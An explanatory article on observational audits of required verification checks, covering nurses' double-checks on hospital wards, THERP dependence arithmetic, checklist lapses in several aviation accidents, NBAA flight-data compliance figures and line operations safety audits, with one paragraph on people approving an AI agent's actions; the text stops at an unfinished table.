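# Observational audits of whether required verification checks are performed

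## Required checks, sign-offs and what makes a check independent

An observational audit of required checks is a planned study in which observers watch normal work, live or recorded, and note whether people perform the verification steps that a rule requires before an action. Most of these studies come from hospital wards and airline cockpits, where a second person often has to confirm a dose or a setting, and somebody then signs, clicks or calls out a response to show that this was done. People who approve AI programs' actions one by one now work under a similar arrangement.

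Suppose a nurse on a children's ward reads a prescription for an infusion, draws up the drug, and asks a colleague to check it, reading the dose aloud. The colleague looks at the syringe and agrees, and both sign. The chart has two signatures, but only one person has read the prescription. If the nurse misread 0.5 ml as 5 ml, the syringe matches the dose she read aloud, so her colleague's comparison doesn't reveal the error.

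Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, found a similar routine on three children's wards in the north of England, through 230 hours of observation backed by interviews. Most medicines there required an independent check by another nurse, but one nurse said that in practice a colleague holds up the bottle and names the drug and the volume she wants, and the other nurse says yes or no. The researchers concluded that this quick exchange had developed as a workable way to get the two registered nurses' signatures required for each medicine.

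### The rule, the check and the sign-off

A required check is a verification step that must be completed under a rule or procedure before an action goes ahead. The rule, the check and the sign-off are easy to confuse because, when all goes well, the check is done as the rule requires and then signed off.

Rules on double-checking vary widely, and many are vague. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, analysed the medicines policies of 82 English hospital trusts, which run the country's public hospitals. All 82 required a double-check for at least some controlled drugs. 78% required one for every medicine given to a child, and 78% required one for medicines that need a "complex" calculation, though few policies defined "complex". Only 63% stated that the check must be independent, and 26% explained how to do an independent check or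 why independence matters. At many trusts, a nurse who only heard a colleague state the dose and agreed with it may therefore have broken no written rule.

Even a detailed rule can mean different things to the people who wrote it and the people who sign under it. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, a study of 16 English trusts, includes a focus group at one trust where, under the policy, the second signature was meant to confirm the right patient, drug and pump settings. The nurses in the group thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe. A nurse who read the policy that way could sign in good faith without looking at the pump. An auditor has to decide beforehand which interpretation to measure checks against.

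A person performs a check by comparing the prepared drug, the switch or the command with a source that could show it to be wrong. *Replies to the Critics of Knowing and Checking*, a paper in epistemology, distinguishes "checking" as what a person intends and does from "checking" as a successful act that delivers the correct result. An observer on a ward can record what the nurse does, but usually cannot see whether she would have caught a wrong dose.

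A sign-off is a statement, click or signature used to record that someone did the required check. Either can happen without the other. One medication safety officer told Halligan and colleagues that a nurse who does the second check should also sign the electronic record to be accountable for it, but that staff thought logging in would take too long. Other hospitals have built the signature into the software. In *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, a protocol for a study at three trusts, Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026) plan to remove an electronic requirement for a second signature as part of a move towards single-checking. Researchers have tested how well signatures match actual checks by comparing records with direct observation.

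### What makes a check independent

A check is independent when a second person reaches a result before hearing or seeing the first person's. It is primed when the first person has already shared information that may influence the second person. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, used this distinction to classify nurses' checks at an Australian children's hospital and found that about 1% of the required double-checks were independent.

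Whether a check is independent depends largely on how one colleague asks another for it. *Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, gives an example of a bad request, which tells the colleague what answer to expect: "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" *Independent double checks*, a poster from the health department of Western Australia, recommends asking the colleague to check that the medication and dose are correct for the patient, without naming either. A safety officer in the survey by Halligan and colleagues drew a sharper contrast, between "can you check this morphine?" and "what is this?"

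A check's independence also depends on the order in which the checker looks at things. According to *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, the checking nurse should compare the original order with the prepared medicine, and look at her colleague's verification only after finishing her own. In the chemotherapy check that ISMP describes, a pharmacist recalculates the prescribed dose, prepares the syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then goes back to the order, recalculates the dose herself and only afterwards compares her figure with the syringe. By this standard, a checker who starts from the label her colleague wrote can be primed by it, even if the colleague says nothing.

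Advice differs on whether the two people must also work apart. WA Health says they should work "alone and apart from each other" until they compare results. Australian Pharmacist's *Double-checking does not always reduce medication errors* describes the policy at the hospital that Westbrook and colleagues studied, which required independent checks but had one nurse verify each item in front of another. Such checks are hard to keep independent, because a nurse who watches a calculation will usually learn its result.

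### How a required check fails

People can fall short of a required check in several ways, and most of them leave the record looking exactly as it should.

| Failure | What happens | Trace in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped | Nobody performs the check | A missing signature or a logged override; none if someone signs anyway |
| Partial | The checker verifies some of the required items and leaves out others | Only where the form has a separate entry for each item and people fill it in truthfully |
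| Primed | The checker hears or sees a colleague's result first | None |
| Joint | Two people work through the task together and arrive at a single result | None |
| After the fact | The check or the signature comes once the action has already happened | A late time, where the system stamps both the action and the signature |
| Inattentive | The checker goes through the motions without taking in what is there | None, unless a log shows an implausibly short interval |

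Skipped checks are easiest to find in paper charts, where they may leave a blank. Software that requires a second signature before continuing leaves no blank, and it gives a hurried nurse a reason to get the signature even if nobody has checked. Overrides are more informative than these signatures. On one ward that Sutherland and colleagues observed, a nurse said she would override the barcode scanner and sign manually because struggling with it would delay a patient's care. An auditor can count such overrides if the system logs them.

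A partial check can miss one required item or several. The Australian policy covered seven: the order, the dose for the patient's weight, the time of the last dose, the drug and its diluent, the calculation, the preparation and the patient's identity. Someone who confirms the first six but never looks at the wristband could still give a correct dose to the wrong child, and a single signature for all seven would not show that the identity check was missed.

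Joint and primed checks overlap, and researchers do not always separate them. In a primed check, one person already has a result and passes it on to the other. In a joint check, two nurses calculate aloud together, each correcting or following the other, so neither starts with a result. Sutherland and colleagues observed nurses talking each other through the process and classified this as primed checking. Westbrook and colleagues used a classification with no separate category for joint checks. In both kinds of check, the two signatures rest on the same reasoning.

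An after-the-fact check is one done or signed after the action it was meant to guard. NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* requires, as part of its definition, that both people complete their checks before the process moves to its next stage. A late check of a running infusion may still limit the harm, since a nurse can stop the pump, but it cannot prevent the wrong drug from entering the line. A late signature does not show whether the check itself was late, because a nurse who checked in time and signed an hour later leaves the same entry as one who did not check until then.

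Inattention is the hardest of these failures to detect, both for observers and for auditors of records. ISMP lists several forms, including checking by habit with little real appraisal and stopping once the first details look right. Trusting a colleague too much has a similar effect. To an observer across the room, a nurse doing any of these can appear to be reading the label.

### The arithmetic of independence

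Suppose two checkers, each working alone, miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, 1% of errors (0.10 × 0.10) get past both. Of 1,000 errors, the first checker misses 100 and the second catches 90 of those, so 10 reach the patient.

Now suppose that the second checker simply follows the first half the time and checks properly otherwise. Of the 100 errors that the first checker missed, 50 pass without scrutiny. The second checker examines the other 50, misses 10% of them, and lets 5 more through. The total is 55, or

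0.10 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 5.5%.

The second check still catches some errors, since a single checker would have missed 10%. But more than five times as many errors get past the pair as would get past two independent checkers, and the record contains two signatures in both cases. If the second checker always follows the first, the pair misses 10%, the same as a single checker.

Engineers who estimate human error in nuclear plants have long used the same calculation in their standard handbook method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). THERP has five levels of dependence between one human action and the next, and *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that all five fit one formula. If *k* is the chance that the later action fails on its own, and *a* is the degree of dependence written as a fraction, then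 the chance that the later action fails after the earlier one has failed is *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*. THERP sets *a* at 0, 1/20 (low dependence), 1/7, 1/2 (high dependence) or 1. The checker who follows half the time therefore has high dependence. Two checkers who each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1%, 1.45%, 2.3%, 5.5% or 10% at these levels, so even low dependence raises the joint misses by nearly half.

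These weights are conventions. Yang and Park point out that THERP's developers assigned them without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them as data arrived, but that analysts have applied them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park's own preliminary estimates, from student operators on a nuclear simulator, range from about 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and the pairs are successive steps in an operating procedure, which is quite different from one nurse checking another. The formula therefore shows how quickly dependence reduces the benefit of a second check, but not how dependent checks on a ward actually are.

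Two checkers can miss the same error even when the first keeps quiet about the dose. ISMP distinguishes errors that arise at random inside one person's head, such as a slip in a calculation, from errors that arise from outside conditions, such as a badly designed label. A second person will rarely repeat the slip, but may misread the label in the same way. Suppose confusing packaging hides 5 of every 100 errors from everyone, and each checker separately misses 5 of the other 95. Each checker then misses 10% overall. Working entirely apart, the pair would miss the 5 hidden errors plus about 0.3 of the others, or roughly 5.3%. That is almost as bad as when the second checker follows the first half the time. Checking separately therefore does not guarantee that the checkers' errors are statistically independent, and the 1% figure is a best case.

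### Approving the actions of an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a given goal, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents pause before certain actions and show an approval request, a prompt for a person to allow or refuse the action. A developer who has set a coding agent to repair a failing test might see a command that deletes a folder, a generated explanation that the folder holds only temporary files, and buttons to allow the command once, allow all such commands from then on, or refuse. The setting that makes the agent pause is the rule, whatever the developer does to find out whether the deletion is safe is the check, and the click is the sign-off. The explanation has the same role as the dose read aloud. A developer who relies on it makes a primed check, while one who opens the folder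 before reading the explanation comes closer to an independent check. If a log stores only the click, an auditor can't tell from it which kind of check the developer made. Clicking the button that allows all such commands removes the requirement, so later deletions proceed without a request.

### Kinds of evidence

Accident reports can establish that a missed or empty check contributed to a particular disaster, but they give no rate, because nobody investigates the flights and infusions on which a missed check did no harm. Direct observation of ordinary work gives the observed rate, which is the share of required checks that an observer saw performed to a stated standard. Comparing this with the documented rate, the share recorded as performed, exposes sign-offs for checks that were not performed. Surveys and interviews can reveal people's reasons for cutting a check short, though Sutherland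 and colleagues caution that interviews yield only "work as disclosed" and miss the informal adaptations the researchers saw on the wards. Experiments can measure how much a check detects when somebody performs it, often by planting known errors to see whether the checker catches them.

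## Aviation accidents in which a checklist item was skipped or confirmed without looking

A cockpit checklist lists the settings that a crew must confirm before each phase of a flight, such as starting the engines or taking off. Airline crews usually work through it aloud, by challenge and response. One pilot reads out an item (the challenge), the pilots look at the relevant switch or instrument, and one of them answers with its position as a spoken sign-off.

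Crews can set the controls as they read the checklist, or set them from memory in a practised order and then read the checklist to verify them. Northwest Airlines allowed the second method in 1987, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988), but its pilots then had to read every item aloud in order while looking at each one. This method gives a crew two chances to get a setting right. However, by the time one pilot reads out "flaps", both already believe they have set them, so it is easy to answer without looking. Pilots who work from memory and never read the list lose the second chance.

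Flaps and slats are panels on the rear and front edges of a wing, respectively, that extend to let an aircraft fly more slowly without stalling. At Northwest, the first officer read the flap challenge, checked the flap handle, the flap indicator and the slat light, and announced the setting, for example "flaps 11". The captain then checked the indicator and gave the same figure. Because the captain heard the figure before looking, the check was primed even when both pilots followed the manual.

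There was little evidence at the time that following checklist procedures exactly reduced errors. At the NTSB's hearing, a NASA psychologist described his research on volunteer airline crews flying a realistic simulator. The crews rarely ignored a checklist completely, and those who kept to the challenge-and-response method tended to make fewer errors. His research was unfinished, and crews who are careful with checklists may be careful in other ways too.

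### Three take-offs without flaps, and a missed switch

Northwest flight 255 took off from Detroit on the evening of 16 August 1987 with its flaps and slats retracted. It barely climbed, struck a light pole beyond the runway and crashed, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground.

The flaps were the first item on the taxi checklist. The captain was required to call for the checklist but never did, and the first officer, whose job was to ask about any abnormal delay, did not ask about it. The voice recorder picked up passing remarks about two other checklist items, the take-off speeds and the trim. According to the flight data recorder, the flap handle stayed in the "up" position from the gate to the impact.

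The NTSB could not establish why the first officer left the flaps up, but it offered a plausible explanation. First officers normally extended the flaps soon after the aircraft left the parking ramp. At that point he was copying down a new airport information broadcast, and he then had to work out whether the aircraft was light enough for a shorter runway. By the time he finished, they had taxied past the point where he always set the flaps, and he may have assumed that he had set them. The before-take-off checklist had included a second flap check until December 1986, eight months before the crash. The airline had kept the item on both lists only while moving it from one to the other, and then removed the duplicate.

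The other defence was an alarm that should have sounded when the pilots advanced the throttles with the flaps up, but it had no power. Investigators traced the fault to one circuit breaker, but could not tell whether someone had opened it, an overload had tripped it, or it had stopped conducting while appearing closed. The crew was also required to check the circuit breakers. On the recording, the first officer begins the item, the captain answers "checked" two seconds later, and the first officer moves on a second after that. The panel was behind the captain's seat, where the first officer could see it better than the captain could. Three seconds allowed little more than a glance, though a proper look might not have helped, since the breaker could have tripped later.

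The crew followed the procedure even less closely at the end of the same list. The first officer read ignition, seat-belt sign and beacon together, answered for the captain that all three were on, and declared the checklist complete. The captain said "On, on, on" three seconds later, though his answers were meant to come before that declaration. Yet the NTSB found that this was the only list the crew had called for and completed almost as the manual required.

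A professor of management science from the University of Miami told the hearing how reliable alarms can encourage such habits. Airline pilots had to call out when they were 1,000 feet from their assigned altitude, but he said many waited for the automatic altitude alert before making the call, so the alert had become the primary check.

Delta flight 1141, a Boeing 727, crashed on take-off from Dallas–Fort Worth on 31 August 1988, killing 14 people. Unlike the Northwest crew a year earlier, who never reached the flap item, the Delta crew read it and gave the expected answer. *Aircraft Accidents and Lessons Unlearned LXIV*, Aviation Lessons Unlearned's commentary on the official report, quotes the second officer reading "Flaps" and the first officer replying "Fifteen, Fifteen, Green Light", meaning that the flaps were at 15 degrees and that the light for the devices on the front of the wing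 was on. But the Los Angeles Times' *Post-Crash Survey Faults Delta for Continued Cockpit ‘Lapses’* reports that the flaps and their control lever were both fully retracted after the crash.

All three members of the cockpit crew said they were sure that the flaps had been set. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reports that they also described a normal take-off roll with no warning lights. It is impossible to tell from the recording whether the first officer looked and saw what he expected, or answered without looking. As at Detroit, the take-off alarm failed, and the board blamed this failure along with the captain and first officer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). Dallas is the harder case for auditors, because an observer who ticked off spoken replies would have marked the flap item as done. At Detroit,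 an observer listening for the taxi checklist would have noticed that it was missing.

On 20 August 2008, Spanair flight 5022, an MD-82 like the Detroit aircraft, also took off with its flaps and slats retracted. It crashed at Madrid, killing 154 people. As at Detroit, the take-off alarm did not sound. The crew had broken off an earlier checklist before reaching the flap item. In the final check before take-off, the first officer recited the expected values, including a flap setting of 11 degrees, and Spanish investigators concluded that he had not compared them with the instruments.

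Before Helios flight 522, a Boeing 737, left Larnaca, Cyprus, on 14 August 2005, maintenance staff had turned its cabin pressure selector from automatic to manual for a test. Greek investigators found that the pilots missed the selector's position three times: during preflight preparation, on the before-start checklist and on the after-take-off checklist. An alarm sounded as the aircraft climbed, but the pilots appear to have mistaken it for the take-off configuration alarm, which made the same sound. They lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died. The voice recorder kept only the last half hour of a much longer flight, so nobody knows what the pilots answered when they reached the selector on the checklists.

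### The Gulfstream at Bedford

The best-documented case involved two pilots who nearly always flew together. On the night of 31 May 2014, their private jet, a Gulfstream G-IV, ran off the end of the runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and burned, killing both pilots, a flight attendant and four passengers. The NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) found that the crew had tried to take off with the gust lock on, which holds the flight controls (elevators, ailerons and rudder) in place to prevent wind damage while the aircraft is parked.

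The crew skipped both steps in the manufacturer's checklists that could have alerted them to the locked controls. They did not release the lock when starting the engines, and once the engines were running, neither of them moved the controls from stop to stop to confirm that every surface moved freely. In the 11 minutes between the passengers' boarding and the aircraft's reaching the runway, the two men hardly spoke, and neither mentioned any of the five checklists due before take-off. One of them could have read a list silently, but the flight data recorder shows no control check.

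More signs of trouble followed. A message about the rudder appeared as the pilots turned onto the runway, and they discounted it, as the manual allowed. The throttles then stopped at about half their usual travel. The pilot in command engaged the autothrottle, which pushed them further, and said he had not been able to do it by hand. The second pilot did not reply. By 80 knots the airflow should have moved the control yoke back from its forward position, and according to their training materials, the pilots should have abandoned the take-off if it had not. The second pilot called "eighty" at the right speed, but the yoke had not moved, and neither pilot used the call as a prompt to look at it. The second pilot made the remaining speed calls correctly.

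A second after the call to lift off, the pilot in command said the lock was on, and he repeated it six times in the next 13 seconds. The NTSB calculated that the pilots could still have stopped on the paved surface if they had begun a full stop within about 11 seconds of his first statement. They started to brake after about 10 seconds but did not cut the power for another four seconds.

Gulfstream had built a mechanical interlock to prevent this mistake. With the gust lock on, the throttles were supposed to move no more than 6 degrees, too little for any real acceleration. When investigators tested this on nine other G-IVs, the throttles moved between 18 and 24 degrees. The FAA had accepted a review of three engineering drawings as proof that the interlock met the rules, and nobody had done a functional test.

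### What the recorder held

The aircraft carried a quick access recorder, which copies flight data to a removable memory card. The card held data from 303 hours of flying and 176 take-offs between 31 August 2013 and the crash, all by the same two pilots. Investigators searched the data from each take-off for control movements. They counted a check as complete if the elevators, ailerons and rudder had all moved from stop to stop, and as partial if only one or two had. They found two complete checks and 16 partial ones. Excluding the accident flight, the crew did not do a complete check before 173 of 175 take-offs, which the NTSB gives as 98%. Before 157 of those take-offs, they did not move any of the three surfaces through its full range.

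The NTSB concluded that the omission was intentional and habitual. The recorder data show the habit, but the intention is inferred from its consistency, since neither pilot survived to explain it. A contract pilot who had flown with the pilot in command two or three times, several years earlier, remembered him doing a complete control check before each flight, though without reading a list. If his memory was right, the pilot had once done the check and later dropped it. He may not have resumed it because skipping it had never left the crew with a locked elevator at take-off. On all 175 earlier take-offs, the elevators began to move at the normal speed. The two men had also flown together for all the aircraft's hours in 2014, so neither had to adapt to a colleague who still did the check.

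Nobody outside the cockpit noticed the problem. The company's manual required pilots to complete every checklist and made wilful disregard of procedures grounds for dismissal, but the chief pilot, who had to enforce these rules, was one of the two pilots. An outside auditor approved the company's safety management in 2010 and again in 2012. The 2012 auditor watched no flights because none were scheduled during the visit, and relied on the pilots' annual simulator tests as evidence that they used checklists properly. The NTSB thought an auditor on board might not have seen the full extent of the problem, an observer effect that any audit of this kind has to deal with.

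### The same check on 143,756 flights

Investigators found no figures on how often other business aviation crews skipped the control check. They suspected that the Bedford pilots might not be unusual, since two people who fly only with each other can both gradually stop following procedures. They therefore asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade body, to measure the rate from flight recorder data.

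NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights from 2013 to 2015 by 379 aircraft of more than 30 types. The de-identified data came from operators that already recorded their flights for safety monitoring. A check was valid if the surface moved fully in both directions, with an allowance for sensor accuracy and control rigging. The surfaces were the same three as at Bedford, plus the spoilers (panels on top of the wing) where the manufacturer required checking them. A flight was compliant only if the crew had checked every required surface.

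| Control check before take-off | Bedford crew, 175 earlier take-offs | Business flights, 2013–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2 (1.1%) | 118,375 (82.3%) |
| Partial | 16 (9.1%) | 22,458 (15.6%) |
| None | 157 (89.7%) | 2,923 (2.0%) |

NBAA called its overall non-compliance rate of 17.66% "very disturbing". Most of that figure is partial checks, which are hard to interpret because the category covers both a pilot who forgot the rudder and one who didn't push it quite far enough. The project team also noted that manufacturers describe the check differently. The 2.03% with no valid check on any surface is a firmer measure of skipping, but it would also include a pilot who moved every surface to just short of the threshold.

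The Bedford crew went without any valid check about 44 times as often as the crews in the larger study. But only about 1% of business operators had a flight data monitoring programme at the time, and those that choose to record their own flights are probably more careful than average, so the true rate of missed checks in business aviation may be higher. It is also unclear from the pooled figures whether many crews skipped the check now and then or a few never did it, and an operator would respond very differently to those two situations. The average aircraft in the study made about 379 flights, so eight aircraft whose crews never checked would be enough to account for all 2,923 flights without a valid check.

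The study also tested whether news of the crash, which killed seven people, changed what pilots did. The share of flights with no check averaged 2.80% before the accident and 1.47% after the preliminary report, which came out within two weeks. Part of that fall may predate the crash, because the rate peaked at 6.29% in January 2013, more than a year earlier. It reached a low of 0.91% in October 2014 and had risen to 2.03% by the end of 2015. The rate of partial checks did not change significantly. Overall non-compliance was 17.66% up to the release of the final accident report and 17.58% in the three months that followed. The crash and the widely read explanation of it had at most a temporary effect on how often crews skipped the check entirely.

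### Why accidents give no rate

The NTSB estimated the effect of the missed item at Detroit by calculating the flight path for different wing settings. It found that with the slats extended, even without flaps, the aircraft would have cleared the light pole by at least 400 feet. Few observers of ordinary work can test the consequences of a missed check in this way.

Even a whole set of crashes gives no rate for the lapse. An earlier NTSB study of accidents between 1978 and 1990 included 10 on take-off, and in 6 of them a checklist that the crew had not started, or had done inadequately, helped cause the crash. Suppose the same lapse occurred on 2% of all take-offs. Take-offs with the lapse would then have crashed about 74 times as often as the rest:

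(0.6 ÷ 0.02) ÷ (0.4 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 74.

If it occurred on 20% of take-offs, the ratio would be only 6. Ten accidents are too few to make either ratio reliable, but a larger problem is that the accident files contain no evidence on whether the true rate is closer to 2% or 20%.

Crashes are also a poor guide to how often take-off alarms fail. When a crew forgets to set the flaps and the alarm works, the pilots can stop or correct the setting, so the flights that crash are mostly those where the alarm did not sound, as at Detroit, Dallas and Madrid.

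Bedford is an exception because the memory card also held data from flights on which nothing went wrong. Investigators could therefore count the missed checks in ordinary flying, and NBAA could then repeat the count across hundreds of aircraft. This works for the control check because doing it always involves a movement that a sensor records, whereas looking at a flap indicator does not. A flight recorder could have shown the position of Delta's flaps on every flight for months, but not whether the first officer looked at the indicator before he answered. Finding out how often pilots reply without looking requires an observer in the cockpit, and observers on ordinary airline flights have reported that departures from procedure are common.

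## What observers find in the cockpit during line operations safety audits

In a line operations safety audit, or LOSA, a trained observer rides in the jump seat, a spare seat behind the pilots, on an ordinary scheduled flight. The pilots are promised that the observer's records will not identify them. The observer later writes an account of what went wrong, how the crew responded and what happened as a result. Airlines already had examiners observe some flights in "line checks", but a pilot can fail a line check, so examiners mostly learn how pilots fly when they are trying to pass.

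### Origins at Delta and Continental

In 1994, managers at Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether pilots applied a new course in crew resource management on real flights. Such training teaches pilots to communicate, share work and check each other's actions. The managers asked researchers at the University of Texas to help. In *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, Klinect, Murray and colleagues, who developed the method, write that the biggest worry was that pilots would change their behavior for the observer. Delta's pilots therefore received a letter explaining that the observations were not tests and that all the data would go directly to the university. Within three months, observers from the airline and the university had watched more than 450 flights.

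These observers rated crews on general qualities such as leadership and workload management. The 1996 audit at Continental Airlines was the first LOSA in the current sense, because the Texas group began to record the specific problems each crew faced, the errors it made and the consequences. As demand grew, the developers set up a private organisation, The LOSA Collaborative, which runs audits for airlines and, if the airline agrees, shares the anonymous results for research. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) is a step-by-step guide for American airlines, which can choose whether to run an audit and whether to share the results with the regulator.

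### Threats, errors and undesired aircraft states

LOSA observers use a scheme called threat and error management to classify what they see. A threat is an event outside the crew's influence that complicates the flight and needs their attention, such as a thunderstorm or a mistake by a controller. An error is something the crew does, or fails to do, that departs from what they or their airline intended. An undesired aircraft state is a position, speed or configuration that results from the crew's actions and clearly reduces the margin of safety.

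Suppose a ground worker interrupts a crew during a checklist, the pilots skip an item when they resume, and the aircraft reaches the runway with its flaps up. Observers would classify the interruption as a threat, the skipped item as an error, and the flap setting as an undesired aircraft state. A skipped required check counts as an error even if it would have found nothing wrong.

For each error, the observer also records who noticed it, what they did and how it turned out. An error is "mismanaged" if it leads to another error or to an undesired aircraft state. Because this label depends only on the outcome, the mismanagement rate reflects luck as well as skill. For example, a crew that never notices a wrong setting has not mismanaged it if the setting happens not to matter, even though a crew that notices it slightly too late has.

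### How an audit works

Before observations begin, airline management and the pilots' union sign an agreement that the data will stay anonymous and nobody will use them for discipline. The LOSA Collaborative refuses to run an audit without this agreement. Pilots receive a letter at least a month ahead. The FAA also advises airlines to wait at least a year after a major accident, because pilots would be unusually sensitive to observation.

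Most observers are working pilots from the same airline. Management and the union each list people they would accept, and the organisers choose from the names on both lists. A few observers come from outside, partly because they notice hazards that the airline's own staff have stopped seeing. Klinect and colleagues describe training that typically takes five days, with two in the classroom, two for trial observations, and one to compare results and correct misunderstandings. If a trial narrative lacks detail and the observer can't fill in the gaps, the coordinator discards it and sends the observer out again.

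At the aircraft, the observer asks the crew for permission. If they refuse, the observer takes another flight without asking why. Many refusals are a reason to suspend the whole audit. During the flight, the observer makes brief notes in a pocket notebook and speaks up only if the flight seems to be in serious and immediate danger. Crews often ask afterwards how they did, and the observer politely declines to say. The observer then writes a narrative of each phase and a coded list of threats and errors, which can take three to four hours for a single flight.

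An analyst then compares the narrative with the codes, adds any codes the observer left out and corrects the wrong ones. Next, a roundtable of three to five people from different parts of the airline checks the coded errors against the manuals. If an observer has recorded a missed callout that no written procedure requires, the group deletes the error. The count is therefore based on the airline's own rules, but neither the analyst nor the roundtable can add a missed check that the observer didn't notice.

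Management receives the final report and chooses targets for improvement, and the pilots hear both the results and the plans. The FAA recommends at least 50 observations for each fleet and a repeat audit every three years. Fifty flights give only a rough estimate of how common an error is. If observers see an error on 8 of 50 randomly chosen flights (16%), the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 29%.

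The developers define a LOSA by ten operating characteristics and do not count an audit that lacks any of them.

| Characteristic | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| Jump-seat observation on ordinary flights | Pilots performing as they would for an examiner |
| Anonymous, confidential, non-punitive data | Fear that a record will reach the boss |
| Voluntary participation | Suspicion that the audit is a disguised test |
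| Joint sponsorship by management and the pilots' union | Use of the audit to spy on or discipline pilots |
| Structured observation form | Patchy notes that leave out the circumstances |
| Trusted and trained observers | Guarded crews and inconsistent coding |
| Trusted place to store the data | Leaks, and records that somebody could trace to a crew |
| Roundtable to verify the data | Miscoded errors, and managers dismissing bad news as inaccurate |
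| Targets drawn from the data | Changes based on anecdote |
| Feedback to pilots | Pilots deciding that nothing came of the audit and resisting the next one |

Half of these are meant to win pilots' trust. By 2003, after more than 2,200 observed flights, Klinect and colleagues knew of no airline that had disciplined a pilot over something an observer saw. How much such promises help crews behave normally under observation is a separate question.

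### Rates in the LOSA archive

By late 2013, The LOSA Collaborative had collected more than 20,000 observations at over 70 airlines. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports the figures that the collaborative's chief executive, James Klinect, presented at an air safety conference that year. Crews made some kind of error on nearly all the flights. Observers recorded a checklist error on 26% of flights, mostly before departure, and at least one case of intentional noncompliance on 49%. On about 35% of flights, the aircraft strayed from its proper speed, height or course, or made an unstable approach (too fast, too steep or out of line near the ground).

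The most common kinds of intentional noncompliance included omitting altitude callouts and performing checklists from memory. Crews also landed when the rules required them to abandon the approach, and started their taxi duties while still on the runway.

All these rates are shares of flights, so they are hard to compare with an observed rate per check. A crew that gets one checklist item out of a hundred wrong adds as much to the 26% as a crew that gets ten wrong. The archive also covers only airlines that chose to have an audit.

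The 49% depends on judging what pilots meant to do. Klinect conceded that "we can't get in the guy's head" and said that observers rely on what they can see and hear. Sometimes this is easy, because crews discuss breaking a procedure in front of the observer. In other cases, observers infer intent from repetition. If a crew misses the same level-off call four or five times in one phase of flight, observers code the misses together as one intentional error. But a pilot who is tired or has lost the habit of making the call could produce the same pattern.

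*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) cites an early LOSA analysis of 314 flights at three airlines, in which intentional noncompliance made up 54% of all errors. In their own observations, Dismukes and Berman did not try to separate deliberate from accidental deviations from procedure, because they usually could not tell them apart with confidence. For example, a captain who fails to call for a checklist may have been distracted, or may habitually leave it to the first officer to start.

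### Whether intentional noncompliance causes other errors

Flights in the archive averaged 2.1 unintentional errors when the crew made no intentional noncompliance errors, 3.9 when they made one, and 7.5 when they made two or more. Mismanaged errors and undesired aircraft states also became more common as intentional errors increased. About a fifth of the intentional errors were mismanaged. Klinect argued that each intentional error may look minor, but that together they show what "a culture of noncompliance can create".

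Part of the link is probably causal. A crew that skips a checklist loses a chance to find a wrongly set switch, which may then cause further problems. However, this explains why errors go uncaught better than why a crew makes more of them.

Sometimes the noncompliance is itself the bad outcome. On one approach, a controller told the crew of a Boeing 777 to maintain 160 knots. The captain told the first officer to ignore the instruction so that the aircraft would be stable by 1,500 feet, and they selected 126 knots without telling the controller. LOSA observers classify a speed more than 10 knots from the controller's instruction as a deviation. The captain's decision caused this deviation, but such cases don't show whether one shortcut leads to other, unrelated errors.

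The rest of the association could arise without any causation, simply because some crews are more careful than others. Imagine that half of all crews take a deliberate shortcut on 20% of their flights and average one unintentional error per flight, while the other half take one on 80% of flights and average six. Half of all flights would then include a shortcut. Those flights would average

(0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 5

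unintentional errors, and the remaining flights would average 2. These results are close to the archive's, although in this example no shortcut ever causes an error.

On the 60 flights that Dismukes and Berman studied, crews that departed from procedure more often before take-off also tended to do so more often afterwards, with a correlation of 0.54. This suggests that crews differ consistently in how closely they follow procedure. But one observer watched each flight from start to finish, so some of the consistency may have come from how much that observer noticed. If some observers record more errors of every kind than others, that would also create a link between intentional and unintentional errors across the archive.

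Difficult flights are a less convincing explanation, because Klinect reported about the same average number of threats whether or not crews broke rules on purpose. But this count gives a brief interruption the same weight as a thunderstorm. The errors could also come first, as when a crew delayed by an honest mistake skips a checklist to catch up.

Analysts could use the narratives, which follow each flight phase by phase, to test whether a crew makes more errors later in a flight when it takes a shortcut before take-off than it does on its other flights. A stronger test would be to reduce one common shortcut in some of an airline's fleets and see whether unrelated errors also fell in those fleets. The archive averages justify treating intentional noncompliance as a warning sign, but they don't show that eliminating it would halve other errors.

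### The NASA study of 60 flights

Dismukes, a NASA scientist, and Berman, an airline pilot with long experience as a LOSA observer, studied why checklists and monitoring fail to catch errors. Berman rode on 60 flights at three airlines between 2005 and 2008. Thirty-nine of the flights were part of a LOSA, and the others followed a similar method, including a letter to crews from the company and the union. He tried to record every observable departure from written procedure. The researchers called these "deviations" rather than errors because circumstances justified some of them, such as a callout that came late because a controller was speaking.

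Berman recorded 899 deviations, with 1 to 38 per flight and an average of 15. Of these, 194 involved checklists and 391 involved monitoring (keeping track of the aircraft and the other pilot's actions). The other 314 involved what the researchers called primary procedures, such as navigating, setting up systems and talking to controllers.

| Deviation | Number | Caught and corrected |
|---|---|---|
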